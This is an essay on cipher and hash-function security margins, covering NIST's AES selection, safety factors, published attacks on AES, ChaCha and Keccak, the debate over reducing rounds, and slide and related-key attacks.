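They objected first that the measure penalises ciphers that attract scrutiny. Rijndael's designers had published the Square attack along with the cipher, and other cryptanalysts quickly built on it. Lucks's *Attacking Seven Rounds of Rijndael under 192-bit and 256-bit Keys* extended it by one round for the two longer keys. The six-round figure for Twofish, by contrast, came from its own designers, and NIST knew of no outside attack on a version of Twofish weakened only by removing rounds. Schneier and colleagues conceded that their measure favours ciphers that few people have analysed, but denied that Twofish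 was one of them. They said that people had tried to attack it and found nothing worth publishing. Knudsen, at least, had tried, announcing an attack on reduced-round Twofish in April 2000 and withdrawing it two days later. Still, a cipher may have few published attacks either because it is strong or because few people have studied it, and NIST had less than two years of public analysis to go on.

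NIST also doubted that anyone could count rounds consistently. Four of the finalists mix in key material before the first round or after the last, and it wasn't obvious whether to count this as part of a round. MARS could be counted as having 16 rounds, 32 rounds or something in between. Twofish, RC6 and MARS need two rounds to alter as much of the block as Rijndael and Serpent alter in one.

This last difference is more of a problem for a margin in rounds than for a ratio. If we count Twofish's rounds in pairs, attackers have broken three of eight, and the ratio is still 8/3, or 2.67. But the ratio does not correct for how much security each round adds, which differed greatly between FEAL and Rijndael.

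The attacks on the finalists varied in what they required. Some worked for only a tiny fraction of keys, some relied on conjectures from experiments, and some needed the ciphertext of almost every possible block. NIST therefore listed the rounds attacked and described each cipher's security margin in one word, "high" for Serpent, Twofish and MARS and "adequate" for RC6 and Rijndael.

Nechvatal and colleagues did not define "high" or "adequate", and they seem to have used no fixed threshold. Ignoring the mixing rounds, 11 of MARS's 16 core rounds had been attacked, or 69 percent. That is nearly the same as Rijndael's seven out of ten, yet NIST rated Rijndael's margin adequate and MARS's high, however MARS's rounds were counted.

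The argument that Rijndael's margin was adequate was that attacks on more than six rounds needed enormous resources, as Daemen and Rijmen pointed out to NIST. The obvious way to extend the Square attack to a seventh round is to guess all 128 bits of the last round's key, which multiplies the work by 2¹²⁸ and is therefore useless against a 128-bit key. Lucks used regularities in how Rijndael derives its round keys to reduce the total to 2¹⁸⁴ basic operations for a 192-bit key and 2²⁰⁰ for a 256-bit key, and called the results "highly impractical". The seven-round attack on the 128-bit version needed almost the whole codebook, and anyone who had that could already look up the decryption of nearly every message under the key.

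NIST received many requests to add rounds anyway and gave several reasons for refusing:

- For some ciphers, it was unclear how to derive the extra round keys, or how the change would affect the existing security analysis.
- NIST would have had to repeat or estimate all the performance tests, which was difficult for hardware and small devices.
- The people who wanted more rounds disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers.
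- Rijndael's and RC6's designers had had a chance to add rounds after the first stage and had not taken it.

Only the first of these reasons has much to do with security. The others concern time, agreement and deference to the designers, which are reasonable grounds for an agency that had to finish a standard but aren't evidence that ten rounds were enough.

NIST's selection team agreed that Rijndael would provide good security for the foreseeable future, ran reasonably efficiently on many platforms, and was flexible enough for later needs. Security was officially the most important criterion, but NIST seems to have treated the margin as a minimum requirement, since Serpent had a much larger one and lost. NIST also limited its dependence on ten rounds being enough. It kept triple-DES as an approved cipher, expected products to go on supporting several ciphers, and planned to re-evaluate AES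 every five years.

### Attacks on AES-128 since 2000

Excluding attacks that barely improve on exhaustive search, the best attack on AES-128 still reaches seven rounds, as it did in 2000. The seven-round attack has become much more efficient, however. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Jean, Derbez and Fouque, 2012) lists the attacks up to that year, including its own, and Nasr and Carlini supplied the latest improvement. The figures below are rounded.

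| Year | Rounds | Chosen plaintexts | Work, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 6 | 2³² | 2⁷² |
| 2008 | 7 | 2¹¹² | 2¹¹⁷ |
| 2010 | 7 | 2¹⁰⁶ | 2¹¹⁰ |
| 2012 | 7 | 2¹⁰⁵ | 2⁹⁹ |
| 2026 | 7 | 2¹⁰⁵ | 2⁸⁹ to 2⁹¹ |

The attacks of 2012 and 2026 are meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker takes 256 blocks that differ only in one byte, follows them through four rounds, and writes down one byte of each result. Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that 25 bytes of the cipher's internal state determine this sequence, so four rounds of AES can produce at most 2²⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable sequences of 256 bytes. The attacker computes a table of the sequences that four rounds can produce in advance. He then guesses the nine key bytes he needs to strip off one round at the beginning and two at the end, and checks whether the sequence he gets is in the table. If it isn't, his guess was wrong.

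A table of 2²⁰⁰ entries is useless against a 128-bit key, but later cryptanalysts shrank it to as few as 2⁸⁰ entries. They also reduced the number of key bytes an attacker must guess. In 2010, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one key byte only changes the order of the 256 values, so an attacker who ignores the order doesn't need to guess that byte. Nasr and Carlini's improvement removes the guess for another byte by using the structure of the AES S-box, which replaces each byte with its inverse in a number system of 256 elements, then applies a linear transformation and adds a constant. Because of this structure, the unknown byte distorts all the values in the same algebraic way. The attacker can compute a fingerprint that the distortion doesn't change, and compare fingerprints instead of trying all 256 possibilities for the byte.

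Nechvatal and colleagues describe a public comment about this S-box from the competition. A formula with only nine terms describes the whole table, far fewer than one would expect for a random table of that size, and the commenter feared that an attacker might exploit this to solve for the key. Twenty-six years later the S-box's structure did help attackers, but in a different kind of attack, and the gain was a factor of a few hundred. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also use the inverse to speed up the seven-round attack in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, a preprint they submitted a day after Anthropic announced its result. They remark that the inverse's usefulness outside algebraic attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined". Cryptanalysts had studied the cipher for a quarter of a century before anyone found this fairly simple idea.

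The attack is still far from practical. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the result, estimates that transmitting 2¹⁰⁵ blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini could test the attack on real seven-round AES only by skipping the two parts that nobody can run. In that test, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys. In a blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptographer calls the result a modest constant-factor improvement and doubts whether the whole speedup would survive if someone worked out every detail.

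An attack on eight rounds with a 128-bit key also looks distant. In Jean and colleagues' list, the best eight-round attacks of this family take 2¹⁷² work against a 192-bit key, and a 128-bit key has only 2¹²⁸ possible values. The work needed for the seven-round attack fell by a factor of about 2²⁶ to 2²⁸ between 2008 and 2026. Even with the same improvement, such an eight-round attack would still be slower than exhaustive search. A new idea could change this suddenly.

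Cryptanalysts have also made recent progress on other kinds of attack. Sun, List and Zhang (2026) still gave six rounds as the record for distinguishers on AES-128, but Yan, Tan and Qi (2026), in *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES*, now claim one on seven rounds that needs less than the full codebook. Kara and Balıkçı (2026), in *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES*, report finding the key of six-round AES from ciphertext alone, if the attacker knows that the plaintext is English text. This is much more realistic than choosing 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts, though the attack covers one round fewer. Practical attacks that need little data cover even fewer rounds, and Kölbl (2026), in *Polytopic Sieving*, reduces the data needed to attack four.

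### The attack on all ten rounds

The *biclique attack*, published in 2011, works on the full cipher. It still tests every key, but it sorts the keys into groups and reuses part of the computation within each group. Jean and colleagues list it as needing about 2¹²⁶ encryptions and 2⁸⁸ chosen plaintexts, compared with 2¹²⁸ encryptions for trying all the keys. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 3 trillion years instead of 11 trillion.

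By the Twofish team's definition, *b* is therefore ten and AES-128 has a safety factor of 1, the score of a broken cipher. AES-256 also has a safety factor of 1, because related-key attacks reach all of its rounds. Schneier and colleagues had feared an academic attack "a decade from now", and it came after eleven years. It did not cause the havoc they had feared, since nobody can use it to read AES traffic, and AES remains the standard cipher almost everywhere.

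The biclique attack also doesn't depend on the number of rounds in the way the ratio requires. It still takes about 2¹²⁵ encryptions on eight rounds, so removing two rounds doesn't halve the work. With the meet-in-the-middle attacks, adding one round turns an attack clearly faster than exhaustive search into one that is slower. If NIST had given Rijndael 18 rounds, the biclique attack might have saved less work, but it might still have saved some. A designer who wanted to prevent every attack of this sort might have to keep adding rounds until reusing work between keys saved nothing.

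The safety factor of AES-128 in 2026 is 1.00 counting the biclique attack and 1.43 counting only attacks that clearly beat exhaustive search. Counting only attacks that someone could run, it is at most 2, because Daemen and Rijmen's five-round attack took only 2⁴⁰ encryptions in 1999. The 1.43 figure seems the most useful, because designers can treat it as a warning long before an attack becomes practical.

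### What one surviving cipher shows

The Twofish team wrote about risks, and a risk can be real even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that someone in 2000 thought a cipher with such a low safety factor was equally likely to have a 50 percent or a 5 percent chance of a practical break within 25 years. The cipher's survival is 0.95/0.50, or about twice, as likely if the chance was 5 percent, so it should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 percent to only about 66 percent.

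Survival also means only that nobody has published a practical break. IBM and the National Security Agency kept differential cryptanalysis secret for more than fifteen years, and a government that could read AES traffic would have good reason to keep that secret too. There is no sign that any government can, but the public record couldn't rule it out.

AES shows that a cipher with a factor below 2 can go without a practical break through a quarter of a century of intensive study. But a factor of 2 didn't protect FEAL-8, which cryptanalysts broke within two years even though it had twice as many rounds as the known attack reached and so met Knudsen's minimum exactly. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because FEAL-8 appeared before anyone had published differential cryptanalysis, while the AES finalists' designers could all defend against it. Still, one of the main reasons for having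 a margin is to protect a cipher against unpublished methods.

Comparing all five finalists' safety factors with their later records wouldn't settle the question either. Once NIST made Rijndael the standard, cryptanalysts had much more reason to attack it than the other four, so the bias NIST had noticed during the competition could only grow.

Recent results suggest how large that bias can be. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using the same AI model on AES and on LEA, a less prominent cipher for small devices. The model made the seven-round attack on AES only a few hundred times faster. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took 2⁸⁶ work, and the model found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic hasn't yet published the LEA attack in full, but its researchers can run it and check that it recovers the key.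 If the result holds, it is a reason to trust a safety factor more when many people have tried to lower it. AES's factor of 10/7 has withstood 26 years of such attempts, while Twofish's 16/6 in 2000 rested on two years of analysis, mostly by its own designers.

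## Whether standard ciphers and hash functions have too many rounds

If years of failed attacks are a reason to trust a cipher's margin, they may also be a reason to think the margin is larger than necessary. In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued that several widely used algorithms would be just as safe and much faster with fewer rounds. He had helped design one of them, the hash function BLAKE2, and had found an early attack on a weakened version of another, the cipher ChaCha.

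He thinks designers are right to start with a large margin, because their failure to break their own design is poor evidence that it is strong, and a break during a competition would eliminate it. He objects that nobody lowers the number of rounds afterwards. He suspects that the people who know enough to question it have no incentive to make cryptography faster, while everyone else lacks the expertise to suggest fewer rounds with confidence. Each algorithm therefore keeps a margin that depends on how cautious its designers were and how it became a standard.

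### The proposal

Daniel J. Bernstein's cipher ChaCha turns a 256-bit key into a long string of random-looking bits, which the sender XORs with the plaintext. Web browsers use the twenty-round version, ChaCha20, to protect traffic. BLAKE2 and the NIST standard SHA-3 are hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint. Attackers try to find two inputs with the same fingerprint (a collision) or an input that produces a given fingerprint (a preimage). Hash functions repeat a round for the same reason ciphers do.

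Aumasson proposed new round counts for all three and for AES. Each safety factor below is the number of rounds divided by the number that had been attacked when he wrote.

| Algorithm | Rounds | Proposed | Speed-up | Rounds attacked | Safety factor, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1× | 7 | 1.43, 1.29 |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5× | 7 | 2.86, 1.14 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4× | 5 | 4.80, 2.00 |
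| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | 1.5× | 2.75 | 4.36, 2.91 |

The old safety factors look arbitrary. SHA-3's is more than three times that of AES-128, and no one has suggested that SHA-3 needs three times as much protection. The new factors are closer together but still uneven. ChaCha's would fall from twice AES's current factor to below it.

The attacks in the table aren't quite comparable, either. Nobody can run the attacks on AES and ChaCha, but researchers have found collisions in five-round SHA-3, in one case after 40 hours on graphics processors. For BLAKE2b, the table includes only preimage attacks on the hash function itself. A distinguisher for its central component covers 8.5 rounds, more than the eight Aumasson would keep. It takes about 2⁴⁷⁴ operations, and he thinks it has little to do with the hash function's security.

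The proposal assumes that every sound design has some number of rounds beyond which adding more doesn't meaningfully improve its security. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the number, so designers have to estimate it from failed attacks. Aumasson reads an attack on a reduced version as evidence in the cipher's favour, because cryptanalysts who publish an attack on seven of twenty rounds have usually tried to break more and failed. The Twofish team counts the same attack against the cipher in its safety factor. Both readings can be right, since the attack shows that seven rounds are too few and that capable people could get no further.

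### Four grades of attack

Aumasson considers it misleading to call a cipher broken whenever a shortcut attack exists, because 2²⁰⁰ operations are no more feasible than 2²⁵⁶. He suggests four grades instead:

- *Analyzed*: the attack exploits the cipher's structure but costs more than exhaustive search once memory is included. His example takes 2¹⁰⁰ time and 2⁸⁰ memory against a 128-bit key.
- *Attacked*: the attack beats exhaustive search on paper but remains impossible, such as 2²²⁰ operations against a 256-bit key.
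- *Wounded*: the attack is close enough to feasible that further improvements could make it practical, for instance at 2¹⁰⁰ operations.
- *Broken*: someone could realistically carry out the attack now or soon, for instance at 2⁸⁰ operations.

Users don't need to act on the first two grades. A wounded cipher may justify a change, depending on what it protects and for how long, and a broken one always does. Aumasson chose numbers of rounds that gave him "strong confidence" that no algorithm on the list would ever be wounded.

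The grades are useful because they separate attacks that only set research records from attacks that pose a threat. But the line between impossible and dangerous is hard to place, as an error in one of Aumasson's examples shows. In the January 2020 version of the paper, he imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations and no extra memory. He says that an attacker with ten billion processor cores, each testing ten billion keys a second, would need more than twelve thousand years for a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key. That chance requires about 2⁸⁰ operations, a millionth of the total, which at 10²⁰ per second take about twelve thousand seconds, or less than three and a half hours.

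That many cores is less far-fetched than it may sound, since the paper also reports that Bitcoin miners computed about 2⁷⁴ hashes every ten minutes, nearly a third of the imagined rate. Even at the full imagined rate, an attacker would need about 400 years to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ operations. The corrected figure supports Aumasson's decision to put 2¹⁰⁰ in the danger zone but makes his general reassurance about such numbers less convincing.

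### What happened to ChaCha

Attacks on ChaCha have been the strongest test of Aumasson's 2019 prediction that attacks on modern algorithms would probably level off. In 2008, he and his colleagues attacked seven of the cipher's twenty rounds with about 2²⁴⁸ operations, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for a full key search. The number of operations needed barely changed over the next decade, and Neves (2018) wrote on a Linux mailing list that every attack seemed to "hit a wall at 8 rounds".

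| Year | Operations for seven rounds of ChaCha |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 2²⁴⁸ |
| 2016 | 2²³⁸ |
| 2017 | 2²³⁵ |
| 2025 | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| 2026 | 2¹⁴² |

The attacker compares ChaCha's output for two nonces, the numbers that accompany messages so that the same key gives different output each time. If the nonces differ in the right place, certain bits partway through the cipher are slightly more likely to take one value than the other. To see this bias, the attacker must run the last rounds backwards from the output, which requires guessing part of the key. The 2008 attack saved work by ignoring key bits that rarely affect the result.

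The best attacks now use *bit puncturing*, which Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo introduced at Eurocrypt 2025. These attacks replace the backward calculation with a simpler formula that usually needs fewer key bits and agrees with the exact calculation more often than chance. Because nobody can run such an attack in full, the estimated number of operations depends partly on untested assumptions. *Divide-and-Conquer Trail Enumeration Puncturing* (2025) acknowledges this problem in the first version of the method and tries to reduce it. The older approach has also improved. *A New Approach to Improved PNB-based Attacks on Reduced-round ChaCha and Salsa* (Paul, Kundu and Chakrabarti, 2025) uses it to attack seven rounds in about 2¹⁶⁸ operations. Even if the estimates for bit puncturing are too optimistic, most of the reduction since 2017 would remain.

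The number of attacked rounds reflects almost none of this progress. Since 2016, the number of operations needed to attack seven rounds of ChaCha has fallen by a factor of about 2⁹⁶, yet ChaCha20's safety factor is still 20/7, or about 2.86. *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the best seven-round attack, which takes 2¹⁴² operations, and an attack on seven and a half rounds that takes 2²⁴². If half rounds count, the safety factor has dropped to 2.67.

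*6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) reports that the work needed to attack six-round ChaCha fell from 2¹²⁷ to 2⁵⁷, which a small cluster of graphics processors could do in minutes. The attacker also needs control over the nonces and about 2⁶¹ bytes of output. Aumasson describes this as more data than all the large cloud companies store together, but his 2019 paper put the capacity of the hard drives sold in 2016 at about 2⁷² bytes, roughly two thousand times as much. Producing the data seems harder than storing it, since a server that encrypted ten gigabytes a second under a single key would need about seven years. The attack is impractical, but it is much closer to practical than the attack on seven-round AES, which needs 2¹⁰⁵ blocks, and it seems fair to call six-round ChaCha wounded.

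Aumasson reviewed his proposals in November 2025 and concluded that all of them had held up. Nobody had published an attack on eight-round ChaCha, and he had found no meaningful progress against AES, SHA-3 or BLAKE2. By his own standard he was right, since an attack that takes 2¹⁴² operations is impractical even against seven-round ChaCha. But he was confident in ChaCha8 partly because he expected progress in attacks to level off, and on ChaCha it did not. That should make us less sure of his prediction, even though it has held so far.

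ChaCha8's security margin depends on how hard the eighth round is to attack. Extending an attack from seven rounds to seven and a half multiplies the number of operations by about 2¹⁰⁰. If the next half round were equally hard, an attack on ChaCha8 would take about 2³⁴² operations and would have to improve by a factor of 2⁸⁶ to match exhaustive search. Attacks on seven rounds improved by more than that in ten years. About 2²⁴⁰ operations were enough to attack seven rounds in 2016 and seven and a half in 2026. At that pace, an attack on all eight rounds would beat exhaustive search in the 2030s, though nobody could run it. This extrapolation is crude, because the two halves of a round may differ and progress is unpredictable. It still suggests that ChaCha8 could plausibly be attacked on paper within a few decades, while a practical break looks remote.

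### Keccak and Kravatte

SHA-3 has 24 rounds because of an attack that the hash function's critics and defenders both consider harmless. A team that included Joan Daemen, one of the designers of Rijndael, submitted the underlying design, Keccak, to NIST's hash function competition with 18 rounds. The team raised the number to 24 after cryptanalysts found a *zero-sum distinguisher* for all 18, which is a way to construct a set of inputs whose outputs XOR to zero. Such sets resemble the sets of plaintexts in the Square attack but are vastly larger. The distinguisher requires about 2¹⁰²⁴ operations, while Aumasson puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 2²⁶⁶. It counted as an attack only because going through every value of Keccak's 1,600-bit internal state would take even longer.

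In 2009, Aumasson and Willi Meier presented distinguishers of this kind for reduced versions of Keccak. Aumasson now calls them perhaps the most contrived and meaningless type of attack ever. He still thinks the increase was probably justified, because in the middle of the competition nobody was sure what the distinguishers meant, and a rival could have used them to argue that Keccak was flawed. By the end of the competition, 24 rounds were clearly a very large margin, but reducing the number might have met resistance. He suspects that alarm over Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance made people even more cautious.

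Keccak's designers seem to agree that 24 rounds are more than most users need. They later proposed KangarooTwelve, a faster hash function with 12 rounds of the same design. They conceded that its margin was smaller but called it comfortable, since the best published collision attacks reached six rounds. KangarooTwelve has twice that many rounds, exactly the minimum ratio Knudsen had recommended for AES. The Internet's standards body has since published a specification of it.

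Another variant, Kravatte, shows that designers can cut too many rounds. It reuses the Keccak round in a keyed function, and the first version had six rounds in some places and only four in others. Its designers, again including Daemen, wanted 128-bit security, meaning that no attack should take much less than 2¹²⁸ operations. Cryptanalysts soon found three attacks on the full design, one of which requires no more than about 2⁶⁵ units of time, memory or data. Aumasson writes that it isn't clear whether these attacks break Kravatte, but on his own scale the most efficient one seems at least close to breaking it.

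Keccak's long record as a hash function didn't protect Kravatte from attack. Attackers of a hash function look for collisions and preimages, while attackers of a keyed function can collect many outputs and try to recover the key. The number of rounds that one kind of attack can break is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a new use needs. People often reuse standard algorithms in ways the designers never analysed, and a generous margin helps in those cases, a benefit that speed tests don't measure.

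### The case for keeping the extra rounds

Bruce Schneier drew the opposite conclusion from new attacks on AES in 2009. Aumasson quotes his advice that if you can break *n* rounds, "you design it with 2n or 3n rounds". Schneier suggested 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256, or perhaps more, so that NIST wouldn't have to revise the standard repeatedly. Aumasson proposes nine rounds for AES-128, seven fewer than Schneier. They are much closer on SHA-3. Researchers have carried out attacks on up to five rounds, so Schneier's rule gives 10 to 15, and Aumasson proposes 10.

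Schneier's rule would give ChaCha 14 to 21 rounds, a range that includes Bernstein's choice of 20. Bernstein (2025), in *The McEliece cryptosystem*, used Aumasson's proposal for ChaCha8 as an example of overconfidence. He agreed that each added round makes attacks harder and that ChaCha8 may never be wounded, but denied that it has "a comfortable security margin". In his view, Aumasson had looked at several attack papers over ten years, seen only small improvements, and assumed that ten years was long enough. The record on seven rounds supports this criticism. Bernstein recommends 20 rounds unless an application needs the speed of 12 or eight.

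In the same talk, Bernstein pointed out that attackers have now broken 48 percent of the 69 first-round submissions to NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. Experts were strikingly overconfident about these systems, which are mostly public-key schemes that depend on particular mathematical problems. This record counts less against Aumasson because he explicitly limited his optimism to ciphers and hash functions, where surprises of that size are rarer.

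Even Aumasson has been more cautious about ChaCha8 in practice. In 2024, a contributor proposed switching the random number generator in Linux from ChaCha20 to ChaCha8. Aumasson (2024) replied on the mailing list that 20 rounds clearly wasted processor time but that eight were "admittedly risky", more because of public relations than because of the cryptography. He thought 12 would be easier to defend.

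Ts'o (2024), a longtime Linux developer, objected that nobody had shown the generator to be a bottleneck. Linux only has to produce keys fast enough, whereas designers in a competition have to care about speed. He compared the extra rounds to the Empire State Building, which people say is ten times stronger than necessary, and said the excess didn't bother him. He also admitted that when a patch removes "unnecessary" protection, he wonders whether its author is preparing an attack. Shortly before, someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a small software project, after spending years gaining its maintainer's trust. A proposal to reduce a margin can therefore reduce trust and take up reviewers' time even if the cryptography is sound.

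### The cost of a spare round and the cost of a replacement

Whether extra rounds are wasteful depends on how much of a system's work they account for. Suppose a server spends 2 percent of its computing time on ChaCha20. Switching to ChaCha8 would save 60 percent of that, or 1.2 percent of the total, which few operators would notice. In a system that spends nearly all its time hashing, the 2.4-fold speed-up for SHA-3 would more than halve the computing time. Aumasson gives blockchains as an example, especially those that use Keccak inside *zero-knowledge proofs*, in which one party proves that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Proving that a hash was computed correctly takes far more work than computing it, so every round adds a lot of work.

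However, an algorithm whose margin turns out to be too small is hard to replace. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article for security managers, estimates that most organisations would take years to change a cryptographic parameter across all their systems, and that some hardware in the field would never get the change. Replacement also can't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. Using fewer rounds is worthwhile only if the computing saved outweighs the expected harm from the added chance of a break. Nobody knows that added chance, but the savings for ordinary encryption are so small that even a slight increase in risk could outweigh them.

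Aumasson (2022) argued that anyone with the budget for a 2¹⁰⁰ attack could find more effective ways into a system than breaking its cipher. If so, such an attack would do little direct harm. But standards bodies and customers may still insist on replacing the cipher, as they would any cipher with a reputation for being broken, and most of the cost would come from that replacement.

The pace of cryptanalysis may also be changing. According to the same article, an AI model can produce a publishable result in about a week for about $100,000. So far the models have improved attacks on Salsa20, ChaCha's close predecessor, by less than a factor of ten, which does not suggest that ChaCha is close to being broken. But these results make slow progress by human researchers over the past decade a less reliable guide to the next one.

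Aumasson doesn't expect standards bodies to change the round numbers of AES, ChaCha20 or SHA-3, and he didn't expect it in 2019 either. He adds that AES is already so fast in hardware that removing a round would gain almost nothing. Efforts to reduce rounds have been more successful in new designs. *Too Much Crypto explained*, a post that Aumasson had a language model draft and then edited heavily, gives as its main example BLAKE3, a hash function with seven rounds that has been adopted by software such as the file system OpenZFS and Rust's package manager. Designers of a new function can use everything cryptanalysts have learned about its predecessors, and they have no installed systems to replace. Anyone who finds seven rounds too few can keep using BLAKE2.

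## Attacks that extra rounds do not stop

Each added round makes differential cryptanalysis and similar attacks harder, as people assume when they argue over round numbers, but extra rounds do little or nothing against some other attacks.

### Slide attacks

Biryukov and Wagner (1999) showed in *Slide Attacks* that repeating a weak round does not make a strong cipher when all the rounds are identical, no matter how many there are. Many designers in the 1990s had believed that enough repetitions would make a cipher strong even if each round was weak.

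Suppose a cipher encrypts a plaintext *P* to a ciphertext *C* by applying the same round *F*, with the same key, over and over. If a second plaintext *P*′ equals *F*(*P*), the value the first encryption reaches after one round, then the second encryption goes through the same values one round ahead. It ends one round past *C*, so its ciphertext *C*′ equals *F*(*C*).

Biryukov and Wagner call this a *slid pair*. It gives the attacker two inputs to a single round, *P* and *C*, and their outputs, *P*′ and *C*′. One round is usually weak enough that he can work out the key from these, however many rounds separate *P* and *C*.

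The attacker can't create a slid pair without knowing the key, but he can wait for one to occur by chance. A set of 2³² plaintexts makes about 2⁶⁴ ordered pairs. With 64-bit blocks, each pair has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of being slid, so he can expect about one. To recognise it, he calculates which key would turn *P* into *P*′ and which would turn *C* into *C*′. The two keys match for a slid pair and almost never match for any other. The work required therefore depends mainly on the block length and how weak the round is.

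TREYFER, a cipher that Gideon Yuval designed for smart cards, takes only 29 bytes of code. Each round is very simple and uses the same eight key bytes. Yuval relied on 32 rounds to make up for this. Biryukov and Wagner could find the key from 2³² known plaintexts with work equal to 2⁴⁴ encryptions, and more rounds would not have changed either number. A smart card of the time needed 6.4 milliseconds per block, so one card would have taken about ten months to produce the data, though several cards with the same key could have shared the job.

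Biryukov and Wagner also devised a variant of DES with 64 rounds, four times the usual number, and a 96-bit key. Half of the key is used in the odd rounds and half in the even rounds. Differential attacks would probably fail against so many rounds, and nobody could try all the keys. But the rounds repeat in pairs, so an attacker can slide one encryption against another by two rounds. A similar method that exploits this repetition needs about 2³³ plaintexts, each chosen after seeing earlier results, and about as much work. Biham and Shamir's attack on ordinary DES needs about 16,000 times as many plaintexts, so by that measure the 64-round version is much easier to break.

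A complicated way of using the key doesn't necessarily prevent these attacks either. Bruce Schneier's cipher Blowfish calculates its lookup tables from a key of up to 448 bits and also adds separate key material in each round. Biryukov and Wagner removed the material added in each round, which made the rounds identical, and could then recover the tables with about 2²⁷ chosen plaintexts. Blowfish as Schneier designed it does not have this weakness.

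The simplest defence is to make the rounds differ from one another. After seeing the attack, Yuval added a round counter to TREYFER, so that each round mixes its own number into the calculation. AES similarly uses a different constant in each step that produces its round keys, and its last round leaves out the mixing step. *New Slide Attacks on Almost Self-Similar Ciphers* (Dunkelman, Keller and colleagues, 2019) notes that an unusual last round hinders slide attacks, and looks for ways around it. The constants seem to be the stronger defence, because they affect the whole cipher and not just the last round.

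### Related-key attacks on AES

AES-256 has 14 rounds, four more than AES-128, but the extra rounds do not make it safer against every kind of attack. *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) describes a related-key attack on all 14 rounds that takes 2⁹⁹·⁵ work, far less than an exhaustive search for even the shorter AES-128 key.

The attacker needs the unusual ability to obtain encryptions and decryptions under four keys that he doesn't know but whose differences he has chosen.

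The attack exploits the *key schedule*, the procedure that derives a round key for each round from the key. In AES-256, the first two round keys are the two halves of the key. The cipher produces the rest by repeating a step that calculates 32 new bytes using only eight S-box lookups. Everything else in the step is XOR, which changes differences predictably. As a result, a difference between two keys spreads slowly, and the attacker can foresee much of its path through the round keys.

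He uses this to cancel differences inside the cipher:

1. In one round, the two round keys differ in a single byte, which puts a difference into one byte of the block.
2. That byte goes through an S-box. The attacker predicts the output difference and is right with a probability of 2⁻⁶.
3. The mixing step spreads the difference to four bytes.
4. The next pair of round keys differs in exactly those four bytes, so the differences cancel and the two blocks are identical again.

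Daemen and Rijmen's minimum of 25 active S-boxes in four rounds holds only if both encryptions use the same key. In a related-key attack, the keys differ, and the attacker can use that difference to keep cancelling differences in the state before they spread. Biryukov and Khovratovich's trail through rounds three to seven has only five active S-boxes, so its probability is 2⁻³⁰.

They also avoid following one trail through the whole cipher. In a *boomerang attack*, the attacker encrypts two plaintexts, changes both ciphertexts by a chosen amount, and decrypts the results. He then checks whether the two new plaintexts differ as expected. This lets him use one trail for the first half of the cipher and an unrelated one for the second half. The second trail has three active S-boxes after the changeover, giving a probability of 2⁻¹⁸. Each trail has to work twice, so an attempt succeeds with a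 probability of (2⁻³⁰ × 2⁻¹⁸)² = 2⁻⁹⁶. The attacker needs a few successes, which brings the total to 2⁹⁹·⁵.

Extra rounds do make this attack harder, unlike a slide attack. *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES Variants* (Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues, 2009) describes attacks on versions of AES-256 with fewer rounds. According to the news site LinuxSecurity, these attacks took 2³⁹ work for nine rounds, 2⁴⁵ for ten and 2⁷⁰ for eleven. If AES-256 had only the ten rounds of AES-128, an attacker with the right related keys could break it on an ordinary computer. The four additional rounds made the attack impractical, but they didn't give AES-256 the protection its key length suggests. A key schedule that spread differences faster would have addressed the cause.

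Related-key attacks have since improved somewhat. *Improved Related-Key Attacks on AES-192* (Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia, 2026) lists a 2022 attack on AES-256 that takes about 2⁹² work but needs more than 100,000 related keys. For AES-192, the work has fallen from 2¹⁷⁶ in 2009 to 2¹²⁴ with four related keys, or 2¹¹⁷ with 2¹⁷ related keys. All of these attacks remain far from practical.

A well-designed system would also never give an attacker the related keys he needs, because it generates each key at random and nobody knows how one differs from another. The relation in the AES-256 attack is especially odd because the attacker specifies it between subkeys partway through the key schedule instead of between the keys themselves.

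Daemen and Rijmen (2012), in *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES*, went further and argued that Biryukov and Khovratovich's attack has little interest even in theory. They tried to state a general rule for which related keys an attacker may use. The obvious rule, which lets him choose freely what to add at two points in the key schedule, is too permissive because he could then recover 160 bits of the key of *any* cipher with about 500 queries. A successful attack under that rule would therefore reveal nothing about AES. They could repair the rule only by banning the harmful choices while keeping the ones that Biryukov and Khovratovich needed, and they called the result "contrived".

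Daemen and Rijmen were defending their own cipher, and a reasonable case can be made against their position. Resistance to related-key attacks was one of their stated goals for Rijndael. Designers also don't control how people use a standard cipher. Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues point out in *Practical Key Recovery Attacks on AES-256 Variants* that attackers had already used related keys against WEP, the original encryption system for Wi-Fi. WEP made the key for each packet by joining a public number to a fixed secret, so its keys were all closely related.

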